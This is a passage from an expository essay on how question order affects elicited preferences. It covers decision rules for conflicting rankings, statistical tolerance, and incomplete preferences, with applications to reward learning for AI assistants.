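A designer who keeps only the shared rankings loses useful information. Salant and Rubinstein imagine someone who ranks x above y above z in a good mood and reverses the ranking in a bad one, as in the last row of the table. No two options are ranked the same way in both moods, so the shared rankings omit the fact that the person never chooses y when all three are available.

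The overlap can also mix preferences with other influences. In another of their examples, a person chooses the best of the first few options they notice, and the number they consider varies with the frame. The shared relation ranks a above b only if the person prefers a and notices it sooner. Attention and preference count equally in this relation, so a preferred option that is harder to notice remains unranked.

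Even if a person ranks two options the same way under every question order, that ranking could be wrong. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that people have a true ranking that circumstances distort, and work backwards from the distorted versions. In one example, a person ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, putting b above a both times.

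Suppose that whenever people reverse two options far apart in their true ranking, they also reverse everything in between. The true ranking could then be c, a, b, d. The first report swaps the middle two options, and the second reverses the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant show that under this assumption, every true ranking consistent with both reports puts a above b.

Other assumptions can instead resolve a conflict between reports. If a voter reports Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another, the reports agree only that Centre is above Right. If mistakes can swap only parties that are next to each other in the true ranking, the true ranking must be Centre, Left, Right. As with the models in the previous section, the answer depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. An advantage of the order-indexed set is that analysts with different assumptions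 can all use it.

### Acting on preferences that disagree

A system can start by removing any option that does worse than some other option under every order. In the first row of the table, this removes c. It then needs a rule for choosing between a and b, for example one of these:

- *Average*: choose the option with the highest average utility across orders.
- *Best worst case*: choose the option whose lowest utility is highest.
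- *Minimax regret*: for each order, calculate how far an option falls short of the best one available, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

With the utilities used above, these rules disagree.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Choice | a | b | a | b | a |

The average and minimax regret select a, because a scores four points higher than b under order 1 and only two points lower under order 2. The worst-case rule selects b because it compares only each option's lowest score, which is 3 for a and 5 for b.

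All three rules require utilities that are comparable across orders. If we multiply the utilities under order 2 by three, a gets 9 and b gets 15. People still prefer b under that order, but all three choices reverse, so the average and minimax regret now choose b and the worst-case rule chooses a.

The worst-case rule also requires a common reference point for utilities across orders. Adding 10 to both utilities under order 2 would switch its choice to a, but wouldn't affect the other two rules because the differences stay the same. A Bradley-Terry model determines only differences between rewards, so a designer who fits a separate model to each order must add a reference point to use the worst-case rule. The designer could give the response "I can't help with that" a reward of zero under every order, but this assumes that people value that response equally whatever came before it.

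Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the system could also choose c, with a utility of 0 under order 1 and 9 under order 2. The largest regrets are now 6 for a, 4 for b and 10 for c, so minimizing the largest regret now selects b instead of a, even though the utilities of a and b haven't changed.

One could also find out more before acting. If the two orders are equally likely to reflect what the person will want, always choosing option a gives an average utility of 6.5. Learning which utilities apply and then choosing the better option gives (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces utility by less than one point. This assumes that the person's answer shows which utilities apply. But the new question also follows earlier ones, so order may affect its answer too, and the person may only repeat what they said before.

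The system could also defer the decision or leave it to the person, for instance by telling them that they seem to prefer the detailed answer after thinking about accuracy and the short one after thinking about readability. This is practical for an assistant that has seen one user's choices many times. In a survey like the one about journalists, nobody answered under both orders, so researchers could show respondents only how other people's answers differed between the two orders.

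Bernheim and Rangel doubt that a choice between one's own earlier choices has special authority. It, too, is made under particular conditions, and people might choose differently under others. Settling that conflict would take a further choice, which would raise the same problem. Still, an assistant may have good reason to let users decide matters that concern only themselves, even if the decision doesn't reveal which earlier answer was right.

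### Too many orders and too little data

Most questionnaires have far more possible orders than people to answer under them, so a study usually can't measure a separate preference for every order. Observing another order can remove a ranking shared by all the observed orders but never add one, so a study of few orders will make people look more consistent than they are.

Designers can reduce the number of entries by grouping orders. If 4,000 people answer ten questions in random order, about 400 will answer a given question first, and about 400 directly after each of the other nine. That gives ten groups large enough to compare. But each group's reported preference is an average over the orders in it. If two earlier questions push people in opposite directions, averaging over a group that contains both kinds of order could hide a conflict that separate entries would show.

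Random error causes the opposite problem, because it can make people look less consistent than they are. Under the literal definition of unambiguous choice, a single slip removes a ranking. Someone who always prefers a but chooses b by mistake 2% of the time has an 87% chance of choosing b at least once in 100 comparisons.

Comparing majorities across orders helps but isn't enough, because samples can differ even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose 55% of people choose a over b under each of ten orders, and a different group of 100 people answers under each one. The chance that a majority chooses a in all ten samples is only about 13%, and the highest and lowest sample rates will differ by about 15 percentage points on average.

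A designer can therefore set a tolerance and count an order as disagreeing only if, say, at most 40 of its 100 people choose a. In this example, this rule would preserve the shared ranking about 98% of the time. But it would also miss many real disagreements. If support for a were 45% under one order, the rule would miss the reversal about 82% of the time.

A different kind of tolerance would accept a ranking of two options that holds under most orders instead of all of them, but this can bring back cycles. In the balanced cycle, each link holds under two-thirds of the orders, so a threshold of 60% would accept all three. In general, the full ranking under any one order can include at most k − 1 of the k links in a cycle, so the links can't all hold under more than (k − 1)/k of the orders. Ruling out every cycle therefore requires each accepted link to hold under more than two-thirds of the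 orders for three options, and more than 95% for 20.

Counting orders also brings back the problem of how to weight them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that an analyst can create any number of slight variations on a condition, so a simple count means little. Weighting each condition by how often people encounter it could give a different result, and people might choose best in a rare condition.

### Leaving out misleading orders

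Reporting a separate preference for each order becomes less useful as people's answers depend more on the order. Goldin and Reck make this objection to Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which gives no guidance about people whose choices depend on the framing. In one of their examples, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Reporting both numbers is honest, but it doesn't show the preferences of customers whose choice depends on the default.

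The objection also applies to shared majorities, which can be wrong unless the order effect is monotone.

Bernheim and Rangel would leave out conditions in which people misunderstood their options. Removing a condition can add rankings but never take any away. They imagine someone who chooses x after hearing the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what the person prefers.

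Researchers could look for similar evidence about question order by asking respondents what they took a question to mean. If many of those who answered the American question first thought the communist question was about a deal to admit both sides' reporters, that would be a reason to exclude their order and report 37%. If many of those who answered the communist question first hadn't realised that refusing could lead Russia to expel American reporters, that would be a reason to exclude their order and report 73%. The researchers should choose the test before they see the results, because excluding either order decides which side has the majority. They can also report the results with and without the suspect order.

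Such evidence may not exist. Goldin and Reck see little reason to think any observed frame is reliable when behaviour depends on ordering. Bernheim and Rangel find problems with other criteria too. Keeping only choices that are consistent with each other doesn't settle which choices to keep, because any single choice is consistent with itself. Keeping only simple choices between two options removes the guarantee against cycles.

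Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, reviews two further proposals. One is to trust only choices that stay the same across contexts, which for question order again leaves only the shared rankings. The other is to trust choices that people make after rational deliberation, which would require researchers to know how people reached their answers as well as what they answered.

Discarding orders to uncover a true preference also assumes that one exists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural economists for making this kind of assumption.

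### Can a preference be incomplete?

A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that economists commonly assume completeness, but that people often manage without it. Someone who knows which of five objects they like best doesn't need to rank the other four.

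The encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in preferences by how a person could fill them, and each kind has a counterpart in the journalists survey. A respondent might have a view about communist reporters that they would discover on reflection. They might be able to settle on either view, with nothing to determine which. Or they might be unable to weigh press freedom against national security, just as someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Respondents of all three kinds could answer differently under different orders, so we can't use the order-indexed set to tell them apart.

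Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers should take such gaps seriously. A reward function gives every option a number, so a reward learner must rank any two options or treat them as equal, even if the person does neither. They suggest representing preferences with partial rankings, or with utilities that are intervals or lists of numbers. An order-indexed set, with one utility per question order, is one such list. They would limit ordinary reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

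Defenders of completeness reply that gaps can lead to losses. The standard argument of this type concerns cycles. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap and can keep paying forever. A gap can cause a milder loss. Suppose someone owns the improved version of a, with utilities of 11 and 4. They swap it for b, which is unranked against it, and then swap b for the original a, which is unranked against b. They end up with something worse than they started with under both orders.

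They can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse under every order than one they have already given up. But then what they should accept depends on what they used to own. Someone who had started with b could reasonably take the original a.

A more practical criticism is that a system has to do something even when two options are unranked, if only to leave things as they are. Suppose it switches only when the new option is better under every order. It will then keep whichever of two unranked options it starts with, so whoever chooses the starting option decides the outcome for every unranked pair, even though the designer has avoided weighting the orders.
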